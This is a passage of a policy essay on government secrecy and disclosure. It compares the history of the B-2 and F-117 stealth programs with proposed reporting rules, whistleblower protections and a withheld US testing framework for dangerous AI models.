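A developer could not easily avoid the institute's trigger by renaming a model or promising never to release it. But the trigger depends on scores from a classified benchmark, which the developer may not have, so either the NSA would have to test models throughout training or the company would have to rely on its own tests. The trigger could also require reports constantly, because a model in training tends to improve week by week and each new version may beat the last. To be workable, the rule would need to set a minimum improvement.

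Reading the order more broadly would be the easiest change, but a company could still refuse to take part. Compulsory access would solve that, though the institute doesn't say which law would let the president demand it. Compulsory reports would burden companies less, but Biden tried something similar on doubtful legal authority. Defenders would also learn less from reports than from access, since an agency can't use a monthly report to search for flaws in a hospital's software.

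How often companies report affects whether the state learns of a model before it is announced. Suppose a developer uses a model internally for six weeks before announcing it, and sends the state a summary every thirteen weeks. If the timing is random, there is a 46 percent chance that a summary falls due during those six weeks. With two months of internal use, the chance is about 67 percent. With monthly reports, at least one would fall due before the announcement in both cases.

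Maheshwari and colleagues avoid the problem by tying reports to events. They want a developer to write a new risk report, arguing that the model is safe to use, whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. They designed a common format for California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice, and would share evidence about threats from insiders mainly with regulators, in confidence. The developer would still decide what counts as "substantially" more capable. State law also gives developers a reason to assess less, because they must summarize "any assessment" of risk and fewer assessments leave less to summarize. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum requirements for the assessments themselves.

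### When a government agency builds the capability

All these rules are written for cases where a company has the dangerous model and the government needs to hear about it. With stealth, the government itself held the secret, and AI may produce more such cases. NSPM-11, which Trump signed on June 5, 2026, allows national security agencies to develop AI internally where commercial products are unsuitable for security or mission reasons.

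Suppose the NSA trained a model that could hack better than any model on the market. California's and New York's laws would not apply, since they regulate commercial developers. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. Executive Order 14409 offers its framework to AI developers who want to approach the government, but does not require an agency to submit its own model. Even if the NSA ran its model through the benchmark, the agency's own director would decide whether the result mattered.

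Under NSPM-11, which replaced an earlier national security memorandum on AI, officials were to issue a policy by early September on governing AI in national security systems, including "implementation and reporting requirements" and a classified annex. The White House text doesn't specify who should receive the reports or mention notifying Congress. Where it does name recipients, they are in the executive branch. For example, an agency that keeps a contractor despite repeated violations of the policy must tell two of the president's advisers within 30 days. This resembles the arrangement that troubled Stratton's subcommittee in 1980, when the officials running the program also decided who could know about it.

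Congress does have a claim to notice under the older laws on secret programs. If the Pentagon put the model in a special access program, section 119 would apply, and *Title 50* of the U.S. Code has similar rules for other departments. According to PolicyRisk's *Congressional Oversight of Controlled Access Programs*, intelligence agencies must notify the relevant committees before creating a "controlled access program", their equivalent of a special access program, and the director of national intelligence must brief those committees on each one at least every six months.

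These duties depend on how an agency restricts access to a program, so the agency may not have to report what the program achieves. An agency might have notified Congress years ago of a program to test network defenses, and the model in it might since have become able to break into most of the networks it was meant to protect. Officials could report this in the six-monthly briefings if they thought to mention it, but the 30-day notice applies only to new programs. The agency wouldn't have to give that notice at all for a model in an ordinary classified program without a special access list.

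Perry had to brief more members of Congress on stealth once the program needed large sums. But an agency that adapts an existing AI model may gain a dangerous capability with a small part of its computing budget, without making a new funding request that lawmakers could question. Congress could learn of most such capabilities by requiring agencies to test their own models on the classified benchmark and report any that cross the threshold to the defense and intelligence committees.

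Confidential reporting to defenders would be harder to arrange. An agency that wants to use a hacking capability abroad has a reason not to tell the companies whose software it exploits, even if American hospitals run the same software. An oversight committee that knew about the capability could at least ask how long the agency intended to leave those hospitals exposed.

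## The case for telling the public

A congressional committee that learns of a dangerous capability in confidence can question the officials in charge, but it usually can't repeat what it hears. Those officials still decide when the public finds out and can wait for a moment that suits them, as Brown arguably did in August 1980. Supporters of public disclosure also argue that ordinary people suffer if a hidden capability fails or gets out of control, and that taxpayers fund secret programs. *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026) notes that the Pentagon has requested $58.5 billion for AI and a joint command network in fiscal 2027.

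The B-2 is useful evidence here, because taxpayers spent most of the 1980s paying for it without seeing the bill.

### The hidden price of the B-2

The Air Force's management directive for the bomber ranked security first, performance second, schedule third and cost last, according to Mahnken. In May 1986 the Pentagon still hadn't published a price. *What You Don't See Is What You Get* (Sweetman, 1986) gave estimates from $35 billion to $80 billion, with the top figure coming from the bomber's opponents. Sweetman explained that the Pentagon classified the figures so that nobody could tell from the flow of money when the aircraft would enter service. That is a fair reason to hide each year's spending, but a weaker one for hiding the total, which reveals little about dates.

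Congress needed the total cost because it was choosing between bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *Lifting the Veil* explained in April 1986 that Rockwell was offering 48 more B-1Bs at $195 million each. Donald Hicks, who held Perry's old job at the Pentagon, said the cost of a stealth bomber would be within 2 or 3 percent of that of each of the first hundred B-1Bs. Most members of Congress had no way to check his estimate. The newspaper accepted unusual secrecy in a program's early stages, but not once the program involved large sums and a choice between competing weapons.

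Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, and William Dickinson, its senior Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger that year. They accepted that some programs had to be secret, but wanted "the maximum portion of our defense effort" to be in the open, and asked for "the most basic numbers" on the bomber. According to *Strategic Bombers* (1990), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, Congress directed the Pentagon to release its cost estimate. Weinberger then released a total estimate of $36.6 billion, though Collier says he held back some of what the letter had requested.

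The Air Force had wanted to publish the budget two years earlier. Verne Orr, its civilian head, recommended this in 1984 with the support of senior officers, but Weinberger blocked it that year and again in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Led to Sticker Shock*. Orr thought the secrecy was unfair to Congress and that the Soviets would learn little from a budget. Weinberger replied that he was trying to frustrate "the Soviets' desire to know".

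In 1985, General Lawrence Skantze argued publicly for keeping even the dollar values secret, but after leaving the Air Force he told the newspaper that the funding "in and of itself did not disclose any technology". He may have changed his mind, or he may have been defending in public a policy that his own service had opposed in private. Congress was then considering an amendment to force publication, and it would have helped members to know that the head of the Air Force agreed with them.

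By June 1989 the official estimate for the B-2 bomber was $70.2 billion, and the government had already committed about $22 billion. Representative John Kasich, a Republican, called this "the worst kind of public policy". Northrop's spokesman, Les Daly, said the sticker shock was "a little bit of a phony deal", and he was partly right. The price seemed to have nearly doubled from the 1986 estimate of $36.6 billion, but that figure was in 1981 dollars. GAO put the same estimate at $58.2 billion with expected inflation, so the real increase by 1989 was about 20 percent. Even so, the Pentagon had kept the yearly spending secret, so the public couldn't see how much had already been spent.

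Once the B-2 bomber was in political trouble, the Air Force and Northrop publicized it much more. Northrop ran television advertisements and gave out coffee mugs that showed a B-2 when filled. The Air Force published photographs from almost every angle, five years of planned spending, and each state's share of the work, including $25.1 billion for California. General Larry Welch, the Air Force chief of staff, denied any political motive and said the service had to release information because the aircraft was about to taxi and fly. That explains why the Air Force released the photographs, but not why it published each state's share of the work.

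### What confidential oversight achieved

Welch also said that "dozens and dozens" of people in Congress had known all the details, but Collier says only eight members knew about the stealth programs. They may be describing different years or different levels of access, since well over eight people had some knowledge of stealth by 1980.

Classified briefings didn't always give members of Congress good information. Representative Mike Synar, a critic of the bomber, attended briefings by the Air Force and Northrop and found them confusing and less than candid. Members who did learn something useful couldn't use it in open debate. In June 1984 Senator Barry Goldwater warned that technicians in universities and the Pentagon had doubts about the bomber "over things that we cannot talk about here", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Stealth Bomber* (1988). Voters who heard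 the warning could learn that there were doubts about the bomber but not what they were.

GAO's auditors did better, issuing five classified reports on the B-2 from 1986 onward. In August 1988, GAO told Congress about a large number of manufacturing defects and inefficient labor. Its first unclassified report came out in February 1990, when the Air Force had completed 1 percent of the flight test program. GAO warned that the Air Force would need at least three more years to finish testing the bomber's critical performance requirements, and that by then Congress would have appropriated over $48 billion and the Air Force would have ordered 31 aircraft.

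Those facts would have helped a voter decide whether the government was buying the bomber too quickly, but would have been almost useless to a Soviet radar designer. GAO put the details of the aircraft's performance in a separate report because they were still classified. It could probably have published the rest years earlier without helping anyone detect a B-2.

### Secrecy, redesign and the end of the Cold War

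The direct cost of secrecy is uncertain. Robert Costello, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, estimated that it added 5 percent to the program's cost, and Mahnken gives perhaps 10 to 15 percent. Two Northrop veterans, program manager James Kinnu and designer Irving Waaland, put it between 10 and 20 percent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Black Bomber Blues* (2012). The program ultimately cost $44.2 billion, so these estimates imply that secrecy added roughly $2 billion to $7 billion.

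Some of this money paid new workers while they waited months for a clearance, and some was probably lost to bad management. One former Northrop supervisor told the Los Angeles Times that he couldn't ask what some of his own staff were doing: "For all I knew, they were going to the movies every day."

Most of the growth in the estimate had other causes. Strategic Air Command decided that the bomber had to fly low as well as high, and engineers found that strong gusts at low altitude would overwhelm its controls. The redesign cost close to $2 billion, and the Pentagon later blamed it for a nearly 16 percent rise in the program's cost, as the Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Bomber Program Costs Rise 16%* reported. GAO found that contractors had started building the aircraft before finishing the design, that the Air Force had underestimated material costs by using a model based on aluminum aircraft,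 and that delays had spread fixed costs over more years. GAO did not list secrecy as a cause.

Secrecy may have made some of these problems worse. The Federation of American Scientists said that parts of the aircraft fit together poorly because of strict compartmentalization within the program. The group was not neutral, since it wanted the bomber cancelled, but engineers who can't discuss their work with each other will probably discover mismatches late.

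Unlike the B-2, the B-1B was built publicly, by Rockwell, but critics still accused the Air Force of hiding the plane's technical problems until production was nearly over. Publishing a program's existence and price doesn't make officials candid about its failures, and a public B-2 program would not necessarily have gone smoothly.

Each B-2 cost over $2 billion mainly because the Air Force bought only 21 of the 132 it had planned. Research and development alone cost $23.4 billion, or $1.1 billion per aircraft. With 132 aircraft, it would have been under $180 million each.

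The order of events helps separate the causes of that cut. In July 1989 Aspin said there was "no chance" that Congress would fund the bomber at the planned rate, which was due to reach about $8 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Capitol Hill Has ‘Sticker Shock’ Over B-2*. The Berlin Wall was still standing. It fell that November, and the following April Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cut the order to 75, citing both cost and the end of the Cold War. The B-2 then failed a stealth test in the summer of 1991, the Soviet Union broke up that December, and in January 1992 Cheney stopped at 20. (President Clinton later paid to convert a test aircraft into the twenty-first.)

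The price had probably doomed the original plan before the Cold War ended, but the cut from 75 to 20 had more to do with the Soviet collapse and the failed test than with the price. Secrecy delayed the argument about the price until the government had spent $22 billion.

Air Force leaders later concluded that secrecy had hurt the bomber. General Arnold Bunch said "we weren't open enough", according to *The First Rule of B-21 Is You Do Not Talk About B-21* (2017), though he didn't elaborate. Bloomberg's *Air Force Chief Vows to Avoid Excess Secrecy Over U.S. Bomber* quotes General David Goldfein, then the Air Force chief of staff, as saying "Keep it secret forever, roll it out, sticker shock". Senator John Glenn had warned Weinberger that hiding the costs was eroding support in Congress.

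Both men assumed that earlier openness would have saved more of the fleet. It might instead have led Congress to cancel the bomber in 1985, before most of the money was spent. For anyone who thinks the B-2 was a waste, that possibility should be an even stronger reason to publish the price.

### Reporters and leaks

Until 1986 most of what the public knew about stealth came from the press, and reporters didn't print everything they knew. The House Armed Services Committee gave Benjamin Schemmer much of the credit for how little was published about stealth between 1977 and 1980, because he had withheld his detailed article when the Pentagon asked. An editor can evidently keep a technical secret, but Schemmer's restraint also let the Pentagon choose when the story came out. In 1980 Perry rewarded him with an exclusive and wanted it printed within three days.

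Admiral Murphy, the Pentagon's top security official, told the committee's investigators that leaks were to be expected and "sometimes could be very important to our country". He opposed prosecutions and harassment of the press, and said that people in every branch of government leaked to influence public opinion. The investigators were appalled to hear this from the man responsible for protecting secrets. But he was right that leaks can be important. The press, not the Air Force, told the public about the B-2's 1988 price rise.

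Leaks are a poor substitute for official publication because leakers choose the facts that help their side. The August 14, 1980, story promoted Carter's bomber policy and the *Aviation Week* item attacked it, and neither source had to answer questions in public.

Reporters did their best work on stealth when they had records to check. Tim Weiner won a Pulitzer Prize in 1988 for reporting on the Pentagon's secret budget. In October 1989 The Washington Post ran Rick Atkinson's three-part series on the B-2's secrecy and cost overruns. The series used military and congressional records and GAO reports, according to a catalogue entry from IRE, an association of investigative journalists. GAO's first unclassified B-2 report came out four months later, so it isn't clear which GAO reports Atkinson had. The series came far too late to affect the first $22 billion.

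### Whistleblowers at AI companies

An AI company's staff may be the only people who know that an unreleased model is dangerous. California's SB 53 gives some of them legal protection. A developer of the most advanced models may not punish or silence an employee who reports a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must let these employees report anonymously inside the company and give those who do monthly updates. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

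The protection is narrow. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not help an engineer who notices something alarming while working on another part of the model. It also doesn't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper, because this part of the law covers only reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate.

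The European Union's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of the Act, goes further. It can protect someone who goes public after the authorities fail to act in time, or who reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger. This is a sensible compromise because it gives officials the first chance to act without letting them suppress a report, though it probably does little for researchers working in San Francisco.

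OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers shows how hard these cases are to judge from outside. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

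The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Talking to METR could have been Korbak's job, and he could still have broken a rule about what to share or how. A company with dangerous models has good reasons for such rules, since details that help an evaluator can also help a thief. It also has an obvious reason to enforce them more strictly against people who embarrass it. To know which happened here, someone would have to check the messages against the policies and compare OpenAI's response with how it had treated similar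 breaches by other staff. An independent investigator could do that without publishing anything sensitive.

If the dispute is about METR, SB 53 may not help the researchers much. Reports to METR are not protected because it is neither a government authority nor a colleague, although a complaint to a manager about the same danger could be. California could fix this by adding independent evaluators to the list of people to whom employees can make protected reports.

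### The US framework that nobody can read

The US government keeps its own rules for testing dangerous models secret. Executive Order 14409 called for a voluntary framework by August 1, 2026. The White House said it had finished on time but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

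The nonprofit Protect Democracy describes how it requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued to enforce the request (Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government first produced 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who saw them, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In September the two sides agreed to narrow the request to the framework's text, the terms for companies joining the software-flaw clearinghouse, the documents identifying the "trusted partners", and the legal authority for all this.

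On October 30 the government refused to release any of it, despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the withheld material, which lists 30 records totaling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document dated July 31, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited exemptions for classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and privileged discussions inside the government. The exemption for privileged discussions normally protects advice given to officials before a decision, so it is an odd fit for a framework that the White House has called finished.

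*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish its AI framework. Some of the criticism is about competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that only big companies have read the rules, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. A small company can't prepare for a review if it doesn't know what the reviewers want.

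Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, is more worried about accountability. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give the government's auditors a role, although audits eventually gave the public a clear picture of the B-2. Hickok contrasts this with drug approvals and car safety, where regulators publish at least some of their criteria and records. She also cites news reports that the administration asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian testing office, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

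Hickok acknowledges a good reason to keep the benchmark itself secret, which is that publishing it could show adversaries which attacks the government can and can't detect.

A column in Semafor defends the wider secrecy on the grounds that the government has little to hide yet. According to the column, AI safety testing is immature, and the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. Protecting that head start is a reason to hide test results and attack methods, but not the terms on which companies take part. If the framework contains little, publishing it would do little harm.

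The Pentagon was more open about its secrecy rules in 1980. Perry's statement listed the five kinds of information about stealth that would stay secret, so people knew what officials would refuse to discuss. The government could publish a similar list for AI without releasing any test questions.

### What officials could publish safely

The executive order has already revealed that a threshold exists. Announcing that a particular model has crossed it is riskier, because spies learn which model to steal and rivals learn what is possible. The risk is much smaller once the developer has released the model and anyone can try it.

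Naming every model that crosses the secret threshold could also reveal where it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models' scores on a hacking test are public, and that models scoring 71 and 80 are named but models scoring 61 and 66 are not. The threshold then probably corresponds to a score between 66 and 71. Each new announcement could narrow the range, and a developer who wanted to avoid the label could aim for 66. Publishing only the number of models that crossed each quarter would prevent most of this, but customers wouldn't know which models they were. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the count promptly and name a model when it goes on sale.

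Officials could say which agencies reviewed a model, and whether any outsiders did, with almost no risk. They should be more careful about naming individual reviewers, whom foreign spies might target, or a small hospital with early access to a powerful model. The public could still learn how many organizations have early access, what kinds they are, and how the government chose them. That would answer much of the complaint about favoritism.

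The most useful thing for the government to publish is what it did to protect people, and when it can do so depends on the measure it took. It can usually disclose right away that it delayed a release or restricted a model to certain users. If it found software flaws, it should normally wait until a patch is ready, since an earlier warning would help attackers find them. It then has to tell the public, because a patch protects only the people who install it.

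The Air Force now similarly discloses some details of the B-2's successor, the B-21, and withholds others. By the time Goldfein spoke to Bloomberg, it had published projected costs, a rough sketch and a list of subcontractors, whereas Brown had refused to name any contractor in 1980. Goldfein still refused to reveal so much that rivals would get "a 10-year head start". The Air Force also kept the value of Northrop's development contract secret, which some senators thought excessive.

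None of this would stop officials from publishing good news early and bad news late. To prevent that, the government would need to set a fixed deadline for each kind of information and require someone outside the agency, such as GAO or a congressional committee, to approve any delay. It would also need to specify what a report must contain. Congress required a cost report on the B-2 in its defense act for fiscal 1993, and GAO (1993) found that the Pentagon's report didn't meet the requirement. The Pentagon disagreed, in part because 758 pages of backup material were available, and never revised the report.

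## Whether the disclosure helped or deterred the Soviet Union

Brown and Ellis disagreed about what Soviet planners would do once they knew that stealth worked. Ellis expected them to have a counter ready for the bomber. Brown expected them to work hard on one but still be behind throughout the 1980s. Declassified intelligence papers and the aircraft's combat record now give some idea of whose guess was better.

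### When it pays to reveal a secret weapon

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that in a long peacetime competition a state can sometimes gain more by signaling a capability that depends on secrecy than it loses on the battlefield. They expect this when the state could do the same job in another way and its rival would struggle to produce a countermeasure. Scholars had previously assumed that states would always hide such capabilities.

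Long explains the reasoning in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), a podcast from the journal International Security. A government can risk one of several ways of finding enemy submarines, but not its only one. It can also risk revealing a weakness that the enemy would need years of construction to fix, but not one that the enemy could fix with a few lines of code. A unique capability that exploits an easily fixed weakness will be "the deepest, darkest secret forever".

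*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives an example of each extreme. In the early 1980s the United States allegedly had a program called Canopy Wing for disrupting Soviet military command, including control of nuclear weapons. The Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily, so the Americans kept the program secret. But after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defense communications to show that Moscow was lying about it. The United States had other ways to listen, and changing codes and procedures would have been slow and expensive for the Soviets.

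Long also thinks revealing a capability is most useful in peacetime, when it can influence what the rival builds. In a war, Long says, a state will simply use the capability. In a crisis, revealing it may make the rival back down, but the rival can then repair the weakness and return to the dispute two years later.

Green and Long's main case is American submarine tracking. In the 1960s the US Navy could follow Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret until a spy ring gave it away. The Soviets then built longer-range missiles so that their submarines could stay close to home. By the 1980s the Americans had recovered some of their tracking capability and believed the Soviets would have great trouble building quieter submarines. This time, admirals discussed the capability openly in Congress. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too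 high to climb. Long thinks this openness was fairly effective, though an American official's account of the aim is weak evidence of its effect in Moscow.

Stealth was a good capability to reveal by these standards. In 1980 the United States also had cruise missiles and low-flying bombers to get past Soviet defenses, and the Soviets could not quickly replace a national radar network.

Green and Long think the United States went further in the 1980s and misled the Soviets about how stealth worked. French intelligence had obtained the "Farewell Dossier", which described most of the KGB's efforts to collect Western technology, and the Americans allegedly used it to decide what false information to supply. But the evidence that they did this for stealth is thin. It comes mainly from one of the campaign's architects at the CIA, who cited unclassified sources.

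Such deception can also backfire. Mahnken describes a missile defense program in which officials planned to blow up a target if an interceptor came close, so that the Soviets would think the interceptor had hit it. They abandoned the deception partly because its discovery would have damaged the Soviet belief in American technology that they were trying to strengthen.

Green and Long's two conditions concern alternatives and countermeasures. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) is an exchange in which David Allison and Stephen Herzog reply to them about a different danger, the spread of the technology itself. That danger matters for stealth because a rival that can't detect a stealth aircraft may still be able to build one. Long's advice to reveal what a rival can't soon counter is therefore incomplete, since the rival may also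 learn from the disclosure what is worth copying.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, makes the more practical criticism that states need not choose between concealing and revealing, because they can reveal what a force can do, such as hit ships from a certain distance, and hide the technical data. Brown had tried almost exactly this. Holmes adds that impressions can differ from performance. Soviet warships with missiles and antennas crowded on deck looked more formidable than better American ships that kept their missiles inside the hull. An announcement may therefore impress a rival for bad reasons, or fail to impress it despite being true.

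### Mahnken's five criteria

Mahnken gives officials five things to consider before they reveal a capability:

- how important the rival thinks it is
- how the rival's bureaucracy will react
- how quickly the rival can counter it
- how much effort the counter will take
- how easily the developer can take the next step

Stealth does well on all five criteria. The Soviets had long spent about 15 percent of their military budget on air defense, roughly as much as on their navy. Their bureaucracy also had a history of reacting expensively to American aircraft. It had started the MiG-25 interceptor and SA-5 missile programs to stop high-flying American planes, but most of those planes never entered service, and neither weapon was much use against the low-flying bombers that did. Countering stealth would be slow and costly. Northrop was already working on curved shapes that would succeed Lockheed's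 flat panels.

But this is partly hindsight. The CIA's deputy director asked for an assessment of Soviet stealth technology in January 1983, according to Richelson, and the national estimate of Soviet reactions came in 1985. Brown had neither in August 1980. The first criterion is also ambiguous, because a rival that takes a weapon seriously will be more impressed by it and will spend more to defeat it.

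### From first contract to wreckage

Mahnken identifies five milestones in a weapon's life. Initiation is when officials authorize the program, and unveiling is when they publicly acknowledge it. Deployment is when the weapon is ready for operations, and employment is when it is used in combat. Compromise is when a rival learns about it in detail.

| Milestone | F-117 | B-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | November 1978 | September 1980 (request for proposals) |
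| Unveiling | November 10, 1988 | October 1981 (contract); November 22, 1988 (aircraft) |
| Deployment | October 1983 | 1997 |
| First combat use | December 1989, Panama | March 1999, Yugoslavia |
| Compromise | March 1999, after a shootdown | Partial, through espionage, by 1981 |

Brown's press conference is in neither column because he announced a technology that both aircraft used. He held it 21 months after the F-117 program began and a few weeks before the Air Force asked for bomber proposals.

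If Mahnken is right that an effective counter usually can't be developed until a weapon has been used in combat or compromised, Soviet engineers faced a delay of many years. The F-117 first saw combat more than nine years after Brown spoke, and the Serbs recovered wreckage more than eighteen years after he spoke.

### What the CIA saw

In the CIA's *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction*, completed in February 1984, an analyst was certain that the Soviets had no stealth program in the 1970s, meaning one that combined shaping with radar-absorbent materials. They had been putting such materials on submarines, aircraft and missile warheads for about twenty years, with modest success. Their published theory was as good as the American work, which is unsurprising given how much Lockheed drew on the work of the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev.

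The analyst then judged that the Soviets had probably intensified their research in the early 1980s "because of the obvious high US interest". This judgment is the best support in the intelligence record for the subcommittee's view that disclosure helped Moscow, but the analyst inferred it from the Soviets' motive. The analyst did not report having seen a development program, though they warned that one could be well along before the CIA noticed it.

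The CIA thought that by 1990 the Soviets would probably treat some existing aircraft and cruise missiles with absorbent materials, cutting their radar cross-section from the front by a factor of ten. Because detection range varies with the fourth root of cross-section, this would shorten the range by 44 percent. That would be a real advantage in some battles, but it was modest compared with the American goal, set in 1974, of cutting the cross-section by a factor of ten thousand.

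The CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Stealth* (1985), a Special National Intelligence Estimate, gave the intelligence agencies' joint judgment. According to Mahnken, the agencies concluded that the Soviets knew of American plans for stealth aircraft but would remain vulnerable to them for at least another decade. They attributed this vulnerability to the limits of Soviet sensors and data processing, the huge cost of replacing existing defenses, a lack of sophisticated ranges for measuring radar echoes, and slow development.

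All of these are industrial problems. Knowing in 1980 that stealth worked would not have solved them, although it gave Soviet planners more time to try. The estimate deserves some skepticism because it included the badly wrong diagram from *Aviation Week*. Its judgments of Soviet factories and radars could still be fairly sound, and the CIA had a spy in a Soviet radar design bureau until 1985.

The CIA's *US Stealth Programs and Technology* (1988) examined what the Soviets were learning from Western publications. The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter* reports that the journalist Bill Sweetman accounted for 40 percent of the references to Western press reports in Soviet writing on stealth. The CIA's analysts thought that the Soviets probably understood the American programs well and had begun their own, and that they "may be at the prototype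 stage".

The 40 percent figure covers only what Soviet authors cited, and secret reports from spies would not appear in a published bibliography. Still, it suggests that Soviet specialists relied on a knowledgeable reporter for details that Brown's press conference had mostly left out. Brown may have helped Sweetman indirectly, since official confirmation gave reporters more reason to pursue stealth and editors more reason to print what they found.

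The CIA was more reassuring about countermeasures. Green and Long quote a 1988 assessment in which analysts said that knowing about American stealth had helped the Soviets anticipate future threats and possibly focus their research on detecting such aircraft. But the analysts had "no evidence" of a Soviet system for detecting them.

The prototype never led to a Soviet stealth aircraft in service. According to The National Interest, Sukhoi unveiled Russia's first stealth fighter prototype in 2009, 26 years after the F-117 became operational. The Soviet Union collapsed during that time, so the delay doesn't show how quickly a stable rival could have copied the technology.

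### The rise in air defense spending

Mahnken, citing Westwick's history of stealth, says that after the Air Force deployed the F-117, the Soviets increased their air defense budget by 8 percent a year to pay for new radars, missiles and interceptors. At that rate, the budget would grow by 47 percent in five years. If air defense still took 15 percent of Soviet military spending, the first year's increase would have been about 1.2 percent of the whole military budget.

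It is hard to say how much of this was a response to stealth. The F-117 was still secret, but the Soviets may have been reacting to Brown's announcement, the bomber contract or press speculation about a stealth fighter. They also had to deal with the B-1B and a growing number of cruise missiles, neither of which was secret. Mahnken himself explains that the B-1 was supposed to make the Soviets buy better interceptors and missiles.

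Soviet officers knew the argument that stealth could drain their budget. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in the mid-1980s that *Krasnaya Zvezda*, the armed forces' newspaper, had accused Washington of planning to use stealth for "economic attrition". The magazine agreed that stealth would be expensive for Moscow, because the Americans were keeping their B-52s and B-1s and the Soviets would have to maintain their old defenses while building new ones against stealth. But *Krasnaya Zvezda* was a propaganda outlet, and its complaint doesn't show that anyone in Moscow changed a budget.

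Mahnken is more confident in a shorter article for War on the Rocks, where he lists the unveiling of the B-2 and F-117 among successful uses of disclosure against the Soviet Union. This is difficult to accept because the Pentagon unveiled both aircraft in November 1988, too late to explain higher spending in the mid-1980s and only a year before the Berlin Wall fell. If disclosure did lead the Soviets to waste money, most of the credit should go to Brown's 1980 announcement and the news coverage that followed.

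There is even less evidence that the announcement deterred anyone. No Soviet document or memoir that Mahnken cites shows that stealth made the leadership more cautious in a crisis. Public claims about American technology could evidently worry Soviet leaders, however. Anatoly Dobrynin, their ambassador in Washington, recalled that they treated Reagan's publicly announced missile defense plan as a real threat, although it was nowhere near working.

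### Stealth in combat

The F-117 came through the 1991 Gulf War unscathed. The Pentagon reported that 80 percent of its bombs hit, but GAO found that between 41 and 60 percent did, which the auditors still called highly effective. These figures measure accuracy, not stealth, but they are a reason to be cautious about official performance claims, because a government that wants to impress a rival has the same reason to exaggerate as one that wants to impress Congress.

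On March 24, 1999, after the opening strikes of NATO's air campaign over Serbia, an American general told his commanders that the score was ten to nothing in favor of the F-117s. On the fourth night of the war, a barrage of SA-3 missiles shot one down northwest of Belgrade, the first F-117 lost in combat. Mahnken attributes the loss to luck, simple but clever Serb tactics and poor planning by overconfident Americans.

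The SA-3 was a Soviet missile from the early 1960s, older than the stealth program, so the Serbs did not need a new weapon that Soviet engineers had developed after hearing Brown. They needed to know how the Americans were flying, which they could learn by watching them. After the shootdown they put some of the wreckage in a Belgrade museum and reportedly gave other pieces to Russia, whose scientists are said to have used them to improve Russian air defenses. A radar engineer would have learned far more from a piece of the aircraft's skin than from Brown's press conference.

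Neither war tested stealth against the defenses it was designed to beat. Iraq and Serbia had much smaller air defense networks than the Soviet Union, and the bomber Ellis worried about didn't enter service until six years after the Soviet Union dissolved. The combat record rules out the strongest version of Ellis's prediction, in which early warning makes stealth useless. It can't show how many bombers the Soviets would have shot down in 1990, with or without the press conference.

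### Why nobody can isolate the press conference

If Soviet stealth research intensified in 1981, Brown's announcement would be an obvious explanation, but so would the leaks earlier in August 1980, the bomber contract of October 1981, or secrets that spies bought from American contractors. Soviet engineers could also have been responding to trade press reports from 1975 and 1976 whose importance they had taken several years to recognize. Once the aircraft were flying in public, the Soviets could also learn from photographs.

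The intelligence record is too vague about dates to separate these causes. The CIA's 1984 paper refers to the "early 1980s" and to American interest in general. In February 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ‘Stealth’ Plane Believed Spotted* cited a newsletter's report that satellites had photographed a possible Soviet stealth fighter and that the Soviets had been working on absorbent coatings for "the last five years or more". That would put the start of the work in early 1981 or before, so it could have been a response to Brown or already under way before the disclosure.

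Soviet planning documents from the months after August 1980 might settle the question. If they showed new money for radar research and quoted Brown, the subcommittee would have a much stronger case. Without them, the most plausible reading is that the press conference made the Soviets somewhat more interested in stealth and somewhat surer that it worked, but had little effect on what they could build. The analysts' explanations for Soviet weakness support that reading. The CIA's failure to find a Soviet counter to stealth supports it less than it seems to, because American intelligence could have missed one.

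### Whether Soviet spending was good news

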